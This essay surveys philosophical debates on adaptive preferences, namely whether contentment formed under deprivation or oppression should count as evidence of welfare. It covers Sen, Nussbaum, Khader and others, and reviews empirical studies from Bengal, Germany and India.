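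The cleaner can appeal to the same reasons. Wanting a raise made him angry every payday, and now he sleeps better. But while the pilot's eyes won't improve however much she wants to see, his wage may depend partly on whether he and the other cleaners want more. If thirty of them still wanted a raise, they might form a union and get it. Each cleaner who stops wanting one is better off that evening but makes the raise less likely for all of them. So these reasons justify his giving up only if the raise is out of reach whatever the cleaners want, and he may never have had a chance to find out whether it is.

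He may not notice this on reflection, because he would reflect with the habits he already has. Friedman's obedient wife, for example, would endorse washing the dishes. Requiring people to reflect with more facts and more distance from their upbringing would identify more of these cases, but the endorsement test would then be about what an improved version of the person would want.

### What a better-informed self would want

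Idealised preferences are what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information or freedom from pressure. They seem to handle the cleaner's case. If he learned what cleaners earn at the factory in the next city and what untreated teeth will mean for his daughter, he may well want the raise again. If so, we can say that his present indifference doesn't reflect his interests, and still judge his welfare by a preference of his own.

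What the pilot would prefer under better conditions depends on which conditions we improve. If we give her all the facts about her eyes and her prospects, she will still prefer physiotherapy. If we instead imagine that the illness had never influenced her, she would probably want to fly. Knowing this is no use to her, and a theory that measured her welfare by it would rate her new life lower for failing to satisfy a wish she doesn't have. To avoid this, we have to say in advance which influences to remove. But we would remove the cleaner's refusals and keep the pilot's blindness only if we already thought there was something wrong with the refusals.

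The philosopher Stéphane Lemaire rejects idealisation altogether. He is a subjectivist, meaning he holds that things are good for a person only if she has a favourable attitude towards them. In *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2016), he argues that only her actual attitudes should count, though she can criticize them from her own point of view. One of his reasons is that a subjectivist theory should not be paternalist in disguise. If the cleaner's welfare depends on what an imaginary, better-informed version of her would want, whoever imagines that version may attribute his own wishes to her.

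Lemaire (2021), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences count against idealisation, which means judging people's welfare by the preferences they would have under better conditions. Oppression had looked like the best argument for idealising, since people who have adapted to it seem to need better preferences than the ones they have. Lemaire thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace these preferences, and that a subjectivist doesn't need to do so to explain why a person's welfare isn't limited to satisfying them. Suppose a cleaner has stopped wanting a raise but still wants his daughter's toothache to stop and still dreads the last week of the month. These are his actual attitudes, and more money would help with both, so a subjectivist could say he would be better off with the raise without inventing another version of him.

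This works as long as adaptation is patchy, as it probably is for most people, because hunger and toothache are hard to get used to. It works less well when adaptation is thorough, as it would be if the labourer wanted neither a school nor anything a school would bring.

Philosophers who measure freedom by preferences face a similar choice. If an option adds to someone's freedom only when she wants it, then taking away what she has stopped wanting does not reduce her freedom. Some have proposed counting reasonable preferences instead of actual ones. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* argues that such remedies are unnecessary, because a person's all-things-considered preferences still indicate whether having an option matters to her self-expression. A man who never votes may still mind very much if the government strikes him off the electoral register,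 because he can no longer refuse to vote.

### Is adaptation a red herring?

All these tests are meant to identify what is wrong with some adaptive preferences. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) claims that if the usual examples are problematic, something other than their being adaptive must explain why. He takes no position on whether they are problematic.

The cleaner has a colleague who never asked for a raise because his parents taught him to care little for money. The colleague pays the same rent, and his son's teeth are just as bad. If the cleaner's indifference is bad for him because it leaves his family without a dentist, his colleague's is equally bad, though no refusal produced it. The pilot's preference did adapt, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Adaptation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem. Anyone who wants to discount the cleaner's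 preference needs another reason, such as a false belief, an unfair wage or the harm to his family, and the fact that the preference adapted adds nothing to that reason.

Adaptation can still matter, however, when preferences are used as evidence of welfare. Suppose a raise would greatly improve the lives of 100 cleaners and hardly affect another 100, and that after being refused one three times, 80 in each group say they aren't bothered about money. Hearing a cleaner say this doesn't help us tell which group he belongs to, because the statement is equally common in both. If the refusals hadn't had this effect, perhaps 10 of the first group and 80 of the second would have said it, and it would have been good evidence that he didn't need the money. Dorsey can accept all this, since adaptation can make a preference uninformative even if it doesn't make it bad. Anyone who treats preferences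 as evidence of welfare therefore has reason to ask whether they are adaptive, but no reason to assume the opposite of what the cleaner says.

Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, replies to Dorsey more directly by arguing that some adaptive preferences do contain an error of their own. He distinguishes a person's judgements of an option by particular criteria from her judgement of what to do, all things considered. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a car that uses little fuel and one with an elegant interior, and gives fuel more weight because she has a long commute. If the first car sells out, she has good reason to buy the second, but no reason to decide that fuel matters less than she thought, because her commute hasn't changed. Eftekhari thinks she also has no reason to decide that the first car uses more fuel than she thought, just as someone who can't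 reach grapes has no reason to decide that they are sour.

The fact that a person can't have something may properly affect what she decides to pursue, but not her reasons for having valued it. Eftekhari doesn't say how much weight this fact should have in the decision. Some people keep pursuing what they can't get because giving up would betray their deepest values, and he doesn't call them irrational.

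By this standard, the pilot makes no mistake if she thinks that flying was wonderful and that she had better do something else, but she does if she has persuaded herself that flying was never much good. Likewise, the cleaner makes no mistake if he reasons that a raise would pay for the dentist, that he won't get one, and that he will be happier if he stops thinking about it. If he concludes instead that money doesn't matter, though his rent and his daughter's teeth haven't changed, his reason for changing his criteria has nothing to do with them. This standard fits the common suspicion of him better than the other tests do, but only because of what he happens to say. His wage would be just as low if he had given up without making the mistake.

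Dorsey could also answer that the error isn't unique to adaptation. A buyer who stops caring about fuel because the salesman flattered her has changed her criteria for an equally irrelevant reason. The fault in both cases is bad reasoning, which can have causes other than a car being unavailable. That seems right, but it does little to weaken Eftekhari's practical advice to ask people why they no longer want something and compare their reasons with what has changed in their lives.

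The answers can be hard to interpret. The pilot has spent two years with patients and may care more about helping people than she did before, which would give her a new reason to rank flying lower. An observer could easily mistake this for sour grapes. Eftekhari notes that poor women who place little value on education may seem to have absorbed the idea that they are inferior. But he cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that such women often show a clear sense of their own worth when they compare themselves with their peers. The labourer may think schooling is pointless for girls like her, or she may have noticed that nobody in the district hires those who finish it.

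The factory could find out more about the cleaner's preference by offering him the raise. If he takes it and books the dentist the same afternoon, his remark that he wasn't bothered about money was poor evidence of what the money was worth to him. Nobody can make the pilot a similar offer. Even if a new treatment restored her sight and she went straight back to flying school, that would not show she had been wrong to prefer physiotherapy while she was blind.

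## Judging a preference by what it costs the person: capability and flourishing

People distrust the cleaner's indifference to money mainly because his daughter needs a dentist and he can't pay for one. Amartya Sen, Martha Nussbaum and the philosopher Serene Khader all start from observations like this. They ask what a person is going without, and they distrust a preference that accompanies a serious loss. They therefore need a view of which losses are serious, but they disagree about who should decide that.

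### Sen on desires and real opportunities

Like Elster, Sen thinks that people tend to stop wanting what they can't get. In a passage that LibreTexts quotes, Sen says that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get".

Wanting less may well make the labourer's days easier, but Sen objects to officials using her contentment to decide what she should get. Suppose a district can afford one water pump. In the hill village, the pump broke last month, and people rate their lives at 4 out of 10. The river village has never had a pump, its women walk two hours a day for water, and people there rate their lives at 7. An official who helps the least satisfied will send the pump to the hill village. The longer the river village goes without one, the more its people get used to walking, and the weaker their claim becomes under this rule.

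Sen thinks the official should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, whether or not they do it. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but she could eat if she chose to. By counting opportunities, the official can treat starvation as a loss and leave the fasting woman alone. Sen also thinks happiness matters in a life, so he judges welfare only partly by capabilities.

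Adaptation is a problem for this approach too. LibreTexts points out that when a community discusses which capabilities to measure, people with low aspirations may leave out the ones they never expect to have. A person may also have an opportunity but believe that it isn't open to her, or that she shouldn't take it. A researcher might record that the labourer could learn to read at the new evening school but has chosen not to. Because capability theorists want to respect such choices, they might leave her alone when a visit from the teacher would have changed her mind.

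### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum's 2001 essay "Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options" discusses women she had met in India. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln. It paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them, but she didn't protest. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. In a village in Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women with no reliable clean water seemed to feel no anger about their conditions. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they went to the local authorities and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

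Elster would ask how these women came to accept their circumstances. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) sets out why Nussbaum thinks this is the wrong test. A preference isn't suspect just because it changed without the person noticing. Many children who dream of being the best opera singer in the world lose the dream this way, and we don't distrust the more modest plans they make as adults. Information doesn't make a preference good either. The Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian organisation, made videos to show women their options. Nussbaum remarks that if the videos had taught women to hide in the house all day, or that they were made for physical abuse, we wouldn't call the result progress. We approve of the videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

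She therefore says openly which goods she relies on. Her list has ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence
- using one's senses, imagination and thought
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, or planning one's own life
- living with others as an equal
- living in relation to animals and nature
- play
- control over one's political and material surroundings

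Nussbaum holds that a just government must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each capability on her list. A woman's preference counts in favor of a capability even if habit taught her to want it, but doesn't count against one that habit taught her not to want. Nussbaum accepts this asymmetry because she judges habits by what they teach people to want.

Sen has always declined to endorse a fixed list. He thinks the relevant capabilities depend on the purpose of the comparison, and that people should choose them through public discussion. He also uses capabilities mostly to compare how well people are doing, while Nussbaum uses them to specify what governments owe to each person. Under Sen's approach, a village meeting dominated by landlords could leave out the capabilities the labourer lacks. Nussbaum's list protects her from that, but someone has to justify the list. Nussbaum hopes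 that people from many cultures will come to agree on it, but she also discounts the preferences of people who reject items on it. Begon notes the danger of a vicious circle, in which the list is binding only on people who already accept it.

Nussbaum's list of capabilities is also no help to officials who can't afford everything on it, as Baber (2017) observes in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*. The list includes a life of normal length, which in a rich country may now mean 85 years. A government can't use Nussbaum's minimum to decide whether to spend money on keeping its citizens alive that long or on giving people in poor countries more years. But Baber admits that judging welfare by preferences doesn't settle this either.

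### Khader's three conditions

Khader wants a standard of welfare that is much less detailed than Nussbaum's list, because she thinks outsiders and the people they hope to help should work out the details together. She reserves the term "inappropriately adaptive" for the preferences that cause concern. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book by the philosopher Ann Cudd, a preference is of this sort if it meets three conditions:

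1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. She might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and lived under better conditions.

All three conditions are needed. The trainee pilot turned to physiotherapy because of an illness, but her preference fails the condition about flourishing because physiotherapy is a good life. A wealthy man who climbs mountains without oxygen may be ruining his health, but his preference fails the condition about circumstances because he was comfortable when he took up climbing. A woman who starves herself for religious reasons, and would do so anywhere, has a preference that fails the condition about change, even if she grew up poor.

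Elsewhere in the book, in a passage quoted by LibreTexts, Khader words the last condition differently, asking whether the person would have formed the preference under better conditions. The two versions can give different answers. For example, a woman of seventy may have always eaten less so that her sons could eat. She would probably never have acquired the habit if she had grown up with plenty of food, but she may keep it now however much food she has. An aid worker needs to know whether she might change, because that determines whether offering her food will help. A historian of the village might be more interested in how poverty had affected her.

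Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require an adaptive preference to be irrational or to form unconsciously. She also denies that such preferences show a lack of autonomy, partly because an aid worker who thinks so may try to fix the woman instead of addressing her poverty. Cudd objects that Khader infers what autonomy is from what would be useful or respectful to say about people. A preference could fail to be autonomous even if telling the person so did only harm. Cudd's objection seems right, but aid workers can still follow Khader's advice, because it doesn't require them to decide whether anyone is autonomous.

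### How outsiders go wrong

Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. One, which Khader calls psychologising the structural, is to treat a choice among very few options as evidence of what a person most wants. An economist makes this mistake by concluding that a labourer with few other options likes field work.

They may also overlook that a person sometimes has to give up one part of flourishing to keep another. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband, although he may infect her with HIV, because refusing would make him angry. She depends on him for money and physical safety, and has decided that losing them would be worse. An observer might wrongly think that she doesn't care about her health or can't stand up for herself. Cudd finds the example odd, since the woman is choosing to risk dying later of HIV rather than sooner of hunger or assault. But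 an outsider who knew only that she didn't use condoms could still miss this.

The remaining mistake is to assume that people are deprived because they live differently. A visitor from a city where old people live alone might pity a widow who shares a room with two grandchildren, and never find out that she would hate to live any other way.

To avoid these mistakes, Khader recommends a procedure she calls deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better for people whether or not they prefer them. Khader's procedure is deliberative because outsiders test their suspicions about a preference by talking with the people who have it. An outsider starts with a vague idea of basic flourishing that people from different cultures could accept, then discusses with the people concerned how the preference affects their lives and what they would lose by giving it up.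 If she still has good reason for concern, she works with them to find a way to change things. LibreTexts gives Ina Conradie's project with women in a South African township as an example of this kind of work.

The conversations may also reveal how much a person wants for herself. Khader rejects the idea that oppressed people generally feel they don't deserve good things. A woman might eat last at every meal but hide some of her earnings from her husband. An aid worker who knows only about the meals may think the woman has no sense of her own worth. If the worker also learns about the money, the worker can build on the concern the woman already has for her own interests.

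### Forced trade-offs and distorted values

Two women in the same village eat after the men and are underfed. One eats last because food is short and her husband needs his strength for the family's only paid work. She would eat with everyone else if there were enough food. The other believes that women ought to eat less than men, and would eat last even at a wedding feast. The first woman has made a forced trade-off, while the second has a distorted value, at least by the standard of basic flourishing.

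The two women need different kinds of help. A bigger food ration would probably be enough for the woman who wants to eat with the others. In the other household, the men might eat most of it, so someone would also have to talk with the family about how food is shared. Khader accepts that choices like the forced trade-off can be rational, and says that outsiders should then change only the conditions. Cudd asks why Khader still calls the preference adaptive in that case, since only the choice is bad. The woman would prefer that everyone had enough, and nothing is wrong with that preference. It would be clearer to say that poverty has restricted her choice without changing what she prefers.

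More money doesn't always improve a person's options. Organisations that lend small sums to poor women often describe the loans as empowering, but Khader notes that some husbands become more violent when their wives earn more. She concludes that extra income empowers a woman only if it helps her to flourish. Cudd worries that this view lets violent husbands decide whether women should have an income. She would raise women's incomes and tackle the violence at the same time.

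### Baber on making the best of a bad situation

Baber thinks that nearly all the famous cases are forced trade-offs. Critics of preference-based welfare, on this view, confuse preferring something with longing for it. A dieter may have stopped craving bread and cheese but would still eat them if they weren't fattening. In the same way, Jayamma may not spend her evenings wishing for a better job, but would take one at once. Baber ranks her options like this:

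better job, no frustration > present job, no frustration > present job, frustration

Jayamma can't get the better job, because kilns don't give such jobs to women like her. She can avoid the frustration, so she does. Baber has a similar ranking for Vasanti:

home without beatings > home with occasional beatings > no home and no beatings

Vasanti believed that she would have to beg and sleep in the street if she left. She put up with the beatings to have somewhere to live, which doesn't mean that she preferred being beaten. When her family took her back, contrary to custom, she left. Baber contrasts her with the hostages in a 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, whose preferences had changed. They became attached to their captors, refused the authorities' help and defended the robbers after their own release.

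If this is right, an economist can judge these women's welfare by their preferences without a list of central goods. Jayamma and Vasanti are badly off because they can get only options they themselves rank low. Baber recommends giving them better options, as do Sen and Nussbaum.

This explanation fits Jayamma and Vasanti well, but it relies on a demanding notion of preference. For Baber, a person prefers whatever she would choose after proper deliberation with all the relevant information. A researcher can't infer this idealised preference directly from what the person says or does. Baber criticises Nussbaum for speculating about what goes on in Jayamma's head. The claim that Jayamma would readily take a better job is also speculation, though very plausible.

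Baber's treatment of moral beliefs is less convincing. In Nigeria, the share of women surveyed who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local rules, and that education and contact with other ways of life taught them to distinguish what the rules allow from what is right. That may be true of some, but a woman who sincerely thought that disobedient wives deserved a beating, and changed her mind after hearing other views, has changed a value. Baber calls her earlier state normative ignorance and Khader would call the value distorted, but on either description, offering her a room of her own in 2003 might not have been enough.

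### Who is overruling whom?

Critics of Nussbaum and Khader say their accounts insult the women they are meant to help. An organisation in Geneva seems to treat the labourer as a child if it decides her contentment doesn't count. Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, argues that Nussbaum fails to show people one kind of respect.

Nussbaum can reply that she asks governments to provide opportunities and lets people refuse them. A monk who could have a family may stay celibate, and his government has no reason to interfere. This answers the charge that she overrules people about how to live, but it is still insulting to be told that one's preference was too unreliable to count when others drew up the list.

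Khader replies that the people concerned help to decide both the aim and the method of any intervention. She also thinks her idea of flourishing is too minimal to impose one culture's values on another. This reply works as long as everyone wants to flourish, and Khader admits that some people may not. In these cases, Cudd suggests looking at the harm to others, since a woman who accepts low wages or beatings may help to keep other women in the same position. That harm gives others a reason to interfere with the labourer for her neighbours' sake, but it doesn't show whether she is wrong about her own good.

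### Misleading about welfare or misleading about justice

Begon argues that a government can often decide what people are owed without deciding whether they have judged their own interests correctly. A preference is adaptive with respect to well-being if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it. She would be better off if she gave it up and got what she then preferred. A preference is adaptive with respect to justice if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A preference can be both, either or neither:

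| | Misleads about her welfare | Does not mislead about her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleads about justice** | A hostage wants to stay with her captor | A widow goes hungry so that her children can eat |
| **Does not mislead about justice** | The fox scorns grapes he has no right to | A woman wants enough to eat |

Sen noted that after the Bengal famine of the 1940s, widows reported far less ill health than widowers did, although they were more malnourished. Begon, drawing on Khader, points out that some of these widows may have had excellent reasons for eating less. A widow might care more about her children than about herself, or she might need healthy children to look after her in old age. Eating less could then be her best option in the circumstances. But her satisfaction with so little is not a reason for a government to spend less on widows' health.

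Begon identifies preferences that mislead about justice by asking whether the person had the central capabilities when she formed the preference. Rejecting an opportunity is evidence that people can do without it only if the person had a real chance to use it, though she doesn't have to value it. A nun who gave up a comfortable life can therefore provide reliable evidence about whether people need comfort, but a woman who has never had any comforts cannot. This avoids the circularity in Nussbaum's account, because people who have tried an item on the list of central capabilities can vote to remove it.

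The list may also change over time. A sixteenth-century villager who ate no better than the widows had no claim to twentieth-century health care, because nobody could have provided it. According to Begon, his preferences were reliable evidence of what people were owed then, but the widows' were not reliable evidence of what people were owed in the 1940s.

Begon's distinction removes much of the insult. An official can tell the widow that she acted sensibly and still send her more food. *Adaptive preferences* (2015) also combines work on welfare and oppression, and argues that each can correct the other's weaknesses. Even with Begon's distinction, the widow might still resent being left out when others decide what everyone is owed, especially if a civil servant who has never been hungry gets a say. And in *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon describes all adaptive preferences as non-autonomous,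 including those she considers rational. Khader would think this brings back some of the disrespect.

### Disabled people's testimony

Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they wouldn't want to be without their disability. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) argues that we should normally believe them. As Begon reports the argument, Nussbaum's list includes bodily health and the use of the senses, so a blind woman seems to lack something central. If she says she is happy to be blind, Nussbaum would apparently have to dismiss this as a way of coping with a tragedy.

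Barnes thinks it matters what a person has adapted to. A battered wife who prefers to stay has adapted to something another person is doing to her. Blindness, by contrast, is a fact about the blind person herself, like her sex or sexuality. Being gay can make life harder, but we don't treat contentment with being gay as a symptom of oppression.

Wrongly distrusting disabled people can do serious harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* notes that the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to doctors denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants, and to health planners giving disabled lives a lower value when they set priorities.

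Begon replies that most of these people don't lack central capabilities, or wouldn't in a society that accommodated them. Using the senses needn't mean using all five. Barnes herself quotes a deaf and blind writer who describes a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". When a deaf person can't find work or get a decent education, it is because employers and schools are set up for hearing people. On Begon's account, a just society must remove these obstacles. If it did so completely and a cure for deafness then became available, deaf people would have no right to the cure. She accepts that many of them would object.

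Other conditions, such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, take away a central capability however society is organised. Begon would not rely on the preferences of people with these conditions when deciding what everyone is owed, but she insists that this doesn't mean they are irrational or wrong about their own lives. Which conditions belong in this group can change, since a person who can't walk may lack mobility until somebody gives her a wheelchair.

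This answer protects most disabled people's testimony, but Begon's test is less even-handed than it looks. Begon requires people to have had an opportunity before they reject it, but doesn't require people who call it essential to have lived without it. A man born deaf may seem unable to judge whether music matters because he has never heard it, but a man who has always been able to hear can't easily judge how much a deaf person misses it. The pilot who lost her sight has lived both with and without it. If she says that her life is as good as it used to be, there is little reason to trust a sighted official over her, although she can't speak for people who were born blind.

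### When the new life has become good for her

A girl of fifteen wants to train as a nurse, but her parents arrange a marriage instead. Twenty years later she has raised four children, runs a large household and has no wish to work in a hospital. Offering her a place at a nursing school now might make her life worse.

Terlazzo's *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) explains how a woman's preference for family life over nursing can be both good and bad for her. Some experiences transform people so much that different things become good for them. Family life may be better for her now, but training as a nurse might have been better for the girl she was, and it would also have transformed her and given her different things to care about. Terlazzo argues that this holds on all the most widely defended theories of welfare.

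On Terlazzo's view, her parents can't show that the marriage was right by pointing out that she is glad of it. They would have to compare it with the life she could have come to love as a nurse. Her contentment is good evidence of what would benefit her today, but poor evidence of what to arrange for her own daughter at fifteen. An aid organisation could reasonably leave the mother alone and pay for her daughter's training.

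This allows for preferences that someone has grown into, but it doesn't apply equally to everything people put up with. A woman can build a life around her children and find it worth living, but it is hard to see how anaemia or a weekly beating could become good for her in the same way.

### A patient who wants her tooth out

Doctors often face these questions with little time to answer them. A woman who cleans private homes comes to a dentist with a toothache. The dentist could save the tooth in three visits, but she would lose a day's pay for each. She asks him to pull the tooth instead. All her older relatives have had teeth pulled, and she thinks of saving teeth as something for rich people.

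*First among equals?* (2024) asks whether preferences like hers, which rest on social injustice and may help to perpetuate it, should have the same authority as a patient's other wishes. Heidarifar (2026), in *Before we judge the preference*, thinks that doctors who start with that question tend either to override the patient for her own good or to accept what she says because it makes sense to her. Heidarifar proposes a "subjectivity-first" approach, in which the doctor begins by asking how the patient became someone for whom this request makes sense. The doctor should also ask whether she has realistic alternatives and, if not, what would have to change for her to have some.

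In *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026), Heidarifar develops the approach and distinguishes two influences on the patient. The "ecosystemic" influences are the norms and material conditions around her, such as her lack of sick pay and the clinic's opening hours. The "configurational" influence is how she interprets and deals with these conditions, as when she decides that saving teeth isn't for people like her.

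Much of this resembles Khader's procedure, in which one also considers a person's conditions before trying to change her mind. Heidarifar goes further by asking why some options never occur to a person. If the dentist asks about her working hours, he may find that she would come to an evening appointment, and that nobody had told her he could save the tooth in a single longer visit. But if he has no evening appointments and she is in pain, he still has to pull the tooth or refuse. Heidarifar accepts that the questions don't lead to a single answer, so the dentist has to judge her preference. He has a strong reason to do as she asks, since refusing wouldn't give her sick pay.

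### What to ask Vasanti

Suppose an organiser from SEWA had met Vasanti while she was still living with her husband, and Vasanti had said she meant to stay. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti thought the beatings were bad but saw them as part of what women have to put up with. The organiser would have good reason to find out why Vasanti was staying, and no reason to think she liked being beaten.

The organiser should see Vasanti alone, since Vasanti may not speak freely in front of her husband. She could ask what Vasanti thinks would happen the day after she left, including where she would sleep and how she would eat. She could also ask what Vasanti's brothers have said about taking her back, and whether Vasanti would leave if she had a room and an income. Some women who say a husband may beat his wife are only describing the local rules, so the organiser should ask separately whether Vasanti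 thinks it is right. One way is to ask what Vasanti would want for a younger sister whose husband hit her.

If Vasanti says that she would leave tomorrow if her brothers would take her in, or that she has thought about leaving but can't earn enough to live on, she is making a forced trade-off. If she said that she would stay even with a house of her own, because a wife who is beaten has usually deserved it, that would suggest a distorted value, and the organiser would want to know whether she had ever heard anyone disagree. Her answer might also mix the two, if she wants to leave but feels that a decent woman wouldn't. Or she might have a reason that the organiser hadn't thought of, such as a sick mother-in-law who depends on her.

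If staying is a trade-off, the organiser can leave Vasanti's values alone and work on her options. With Vasanti's permission, she could ask the brothers whether they would take her in. She could also find Vasanti a safe place to stay, tell her what legal protection she has and help her earn money. None of this overrules Vasanti, who can still decide to stay. Reporting the husband to the police against her wishes would be much harder to justify, because she might have to go home to him that night. If Vasanti's values seem to be the obstacle, the organiser can introduce her to women who have left violent husbands and let her argue with them. The organiser should still make the practical offers, since Vasanti may find it easier to say that beatings are wrong once she has somewhere to go.

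Vasanti did leave, and her brothers lent her money for a machine that rolls the edges of saris. In a lecture, Nussbaum (2012) explains that Vasanti disliked depending on them, because they had families of their own and could have stopped helping at any time. With SEWA's help she got a bank loan, repaid her brothers and then paid off almost all of the bank's loan. She had wanted a home without beatings, and once she had one, she wanted an income that nobody could take away. An organiser who assumed that living with her brothers was enough for her would have missed the second wish.

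## How far preferences do adapt: the evidence

Vasanti's wish for her own income became clear only after she had a safe home, and it took someone who knew her to notice. To find out how often people adapt their wishes to their circumstances, researchers need to study many more people and have some way of comparing them. They have run surveys and experiments, but they have not all measured the same thing. Some asked people to rate their lives or their health, some asked which of several arrangements people preferred, and some may have recorded only what people were willing to tell a stranger.

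### Widows, widowers and people who become disabled

Sen's figures on widows come from a health survey of villages around Singur, near Calcutta, conducted in 1944, soon after the Bengal famine, and published in Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). Sen reports that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. No widows described their health as indifferent.

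These health ratings were taken at a single time, so we can't tell from them whether the widows' answers had changed. The widows may have felt well, used the word "ill" only for worse conditions than the widowers did, or thought their aches didn't need a doctor's attention. They may also have been younger on average than the widowers, since many Bengali girls married much older men.

Researchers can observe changes in people's satisfaction with life directly by interviewing the same people every year. A 2007 study by the psychologist Richard Lucas followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled while taking part in national surveys. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary) and recovered little afterwards. A year later, the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used British survey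 data to estimate that people regained about half of the lost satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one. The two studies differ on how much people recover, but neither supports the popular belief that people soon return to their earlier level of satisfaction.

This can be true even though the colostomy patients' moods were much like everyone else's, because mood and satisfaction are different ratings. A man may enjoy his breakfast as much as ever and still give his life a 5 because he can no longer work. Comparing patients with other people also reveals less than following the same people over time, because it doesn't show how happy the patients were before they fell ill.

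We can't judge individual cases from an average either. The pilot who became a physiotherapist may have recovered completely while somebody else in the survey never did. The fall in satisfaction also doesn't show how much of the harm comes from the impairment and how much from losing a job or being unable to get into the cinema, which Barnes and Begon would want to know.

### East and West Germans

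Germany came close to providing a test of whether people grow to prefer the institutions they live under, because the victors of the Second World War, not the Germans, decided which part of the country would be Communist from 1945 to 1990. *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln 2006) compared about 7,000 answers from East Germans with 11,400 from West Germans, collected after reunification, in 1997 and 2002. Interviewers had asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who were unemployed, ill, old or in need of care, with possible answers ranging from "only the state" to "only private forces".

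In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to give the state all or most of the responsibility. The difference was larger among people who had lived longer under Communism. It was 3 to 11 points, depending on the question, among those born after 1975, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Older people in the West tended to want less from the state than younger ones did, so age alone can't explain the larger difference among older people.

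These answers rank ways of running a country. In the imaginary region of farms and factory towns, the two populations differed by 80 points. A difference of about 16 points would arise if living under Communism had changed the answer of roughly one person in six, though it might have changed more people's answers, with some of the changes cancelling out. Even in 2017, 48 per cent of East Germans and 35 per cent of West Germans thought supporting families was mainly the state's job, so many people in both parts of the country disagreed with their neighbours. A government can still learn something from preferences that overlap this much.

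Some of the difference isn't adaptation. Incomes in the East were about four fifths of those in the West, and unemployment was twice as high, so East Germans had more to gain from public spending. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for the money flowing to poorer regions, the difference shrank by about a quarter. East Germans were also more inclined to believe that social conditions determine how people's lives turn out. That belief gives them a reason to want more help from the state, and if it is true, they have learned something rather than adapted.

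The two populations may also have differed from the start. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) shows that social and economic differences along the later border existed before the Second World War, and that a fifth of the East German population, not a random sample, fled west before the Berlin Wall was built in 1961. If the people who left were those who most disliked an active state, those who stayed would have favoured it even if Communism had changed nobody's preferences.

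Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that if migration explained everything, each person's views should have stayed the same after reunification, but many East Germans moved towards Western views between 1997 and 2002. This shows that views could change when conditions did, though not how much of the original difference Communism had produced. The figure of one person in six is probably too high.

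### Television and school lessons in India

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed women in rural India for three years while cable television was spreading. After cable reached a village, women there became less likely to say it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of these results. The survey covered 180 villages, but only 21 of them got cable during the three years, so the findings depend on what happened in those 21. The women had considered six situations in which a husband might beat his wife. Iversen and Palmer-Jones calculated how the share who found a beating acceptable changed in each:

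| Situation | Change after cable arrived (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| She cooks badly | −7.1 |
| She misuses household money | −5.4 |
| She neglects the children | −3.6 |
| She shows disrespect | −2.8 |
| He suspects her of being unfaithful | +1.3 |
| She leaves home without telling him | +1.6 |

Only the first three changes are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation didn't rise. So cable may have led some women to stop accepting a burnt dinner as a reason for beating, without leading them to reject beating altogether.

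The question about money also shows how much survey results depend on wording. Jensen and Oster described it as asking about a wife whose family fails to provide the expected money or jewellery. About 80 per cent of the women in Tamil Nadu seemed to approve of beating her, while in a national survey only 3.1 per cent did. But after a dowry murder in the news, the interviewers had changed the question to ask about a wife who takes household money for herself. Without this question, the overall effect of cable television on attitudes to beating is a third smaller and may be due to chance.

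Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found almost no effect on women who had never been to school, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. These women watched less television, though some saw it in other people's houses. The labourer belongs to this group, and on this evidence a cable connection in her village would have changed little for her. But so few villages got cable that the survey could easily have missed a small effect or produced a false one.

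A school programme in the northern state of Haryana provides firmer evidence, because researchers chose at random which schools would get it. Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran (2021), in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, studied 314 government schools and about 14,000 pupils. In each of 150 schools, the human rights organisation Breakthrough held 27 classes over two and a half years. In one class, pupils listed who did which chores at home, noticed that it was mostly women and girls, and discussed whether that was fair. They also discussed why women cook at home while men cook in restaurants, where the work earns more respect.

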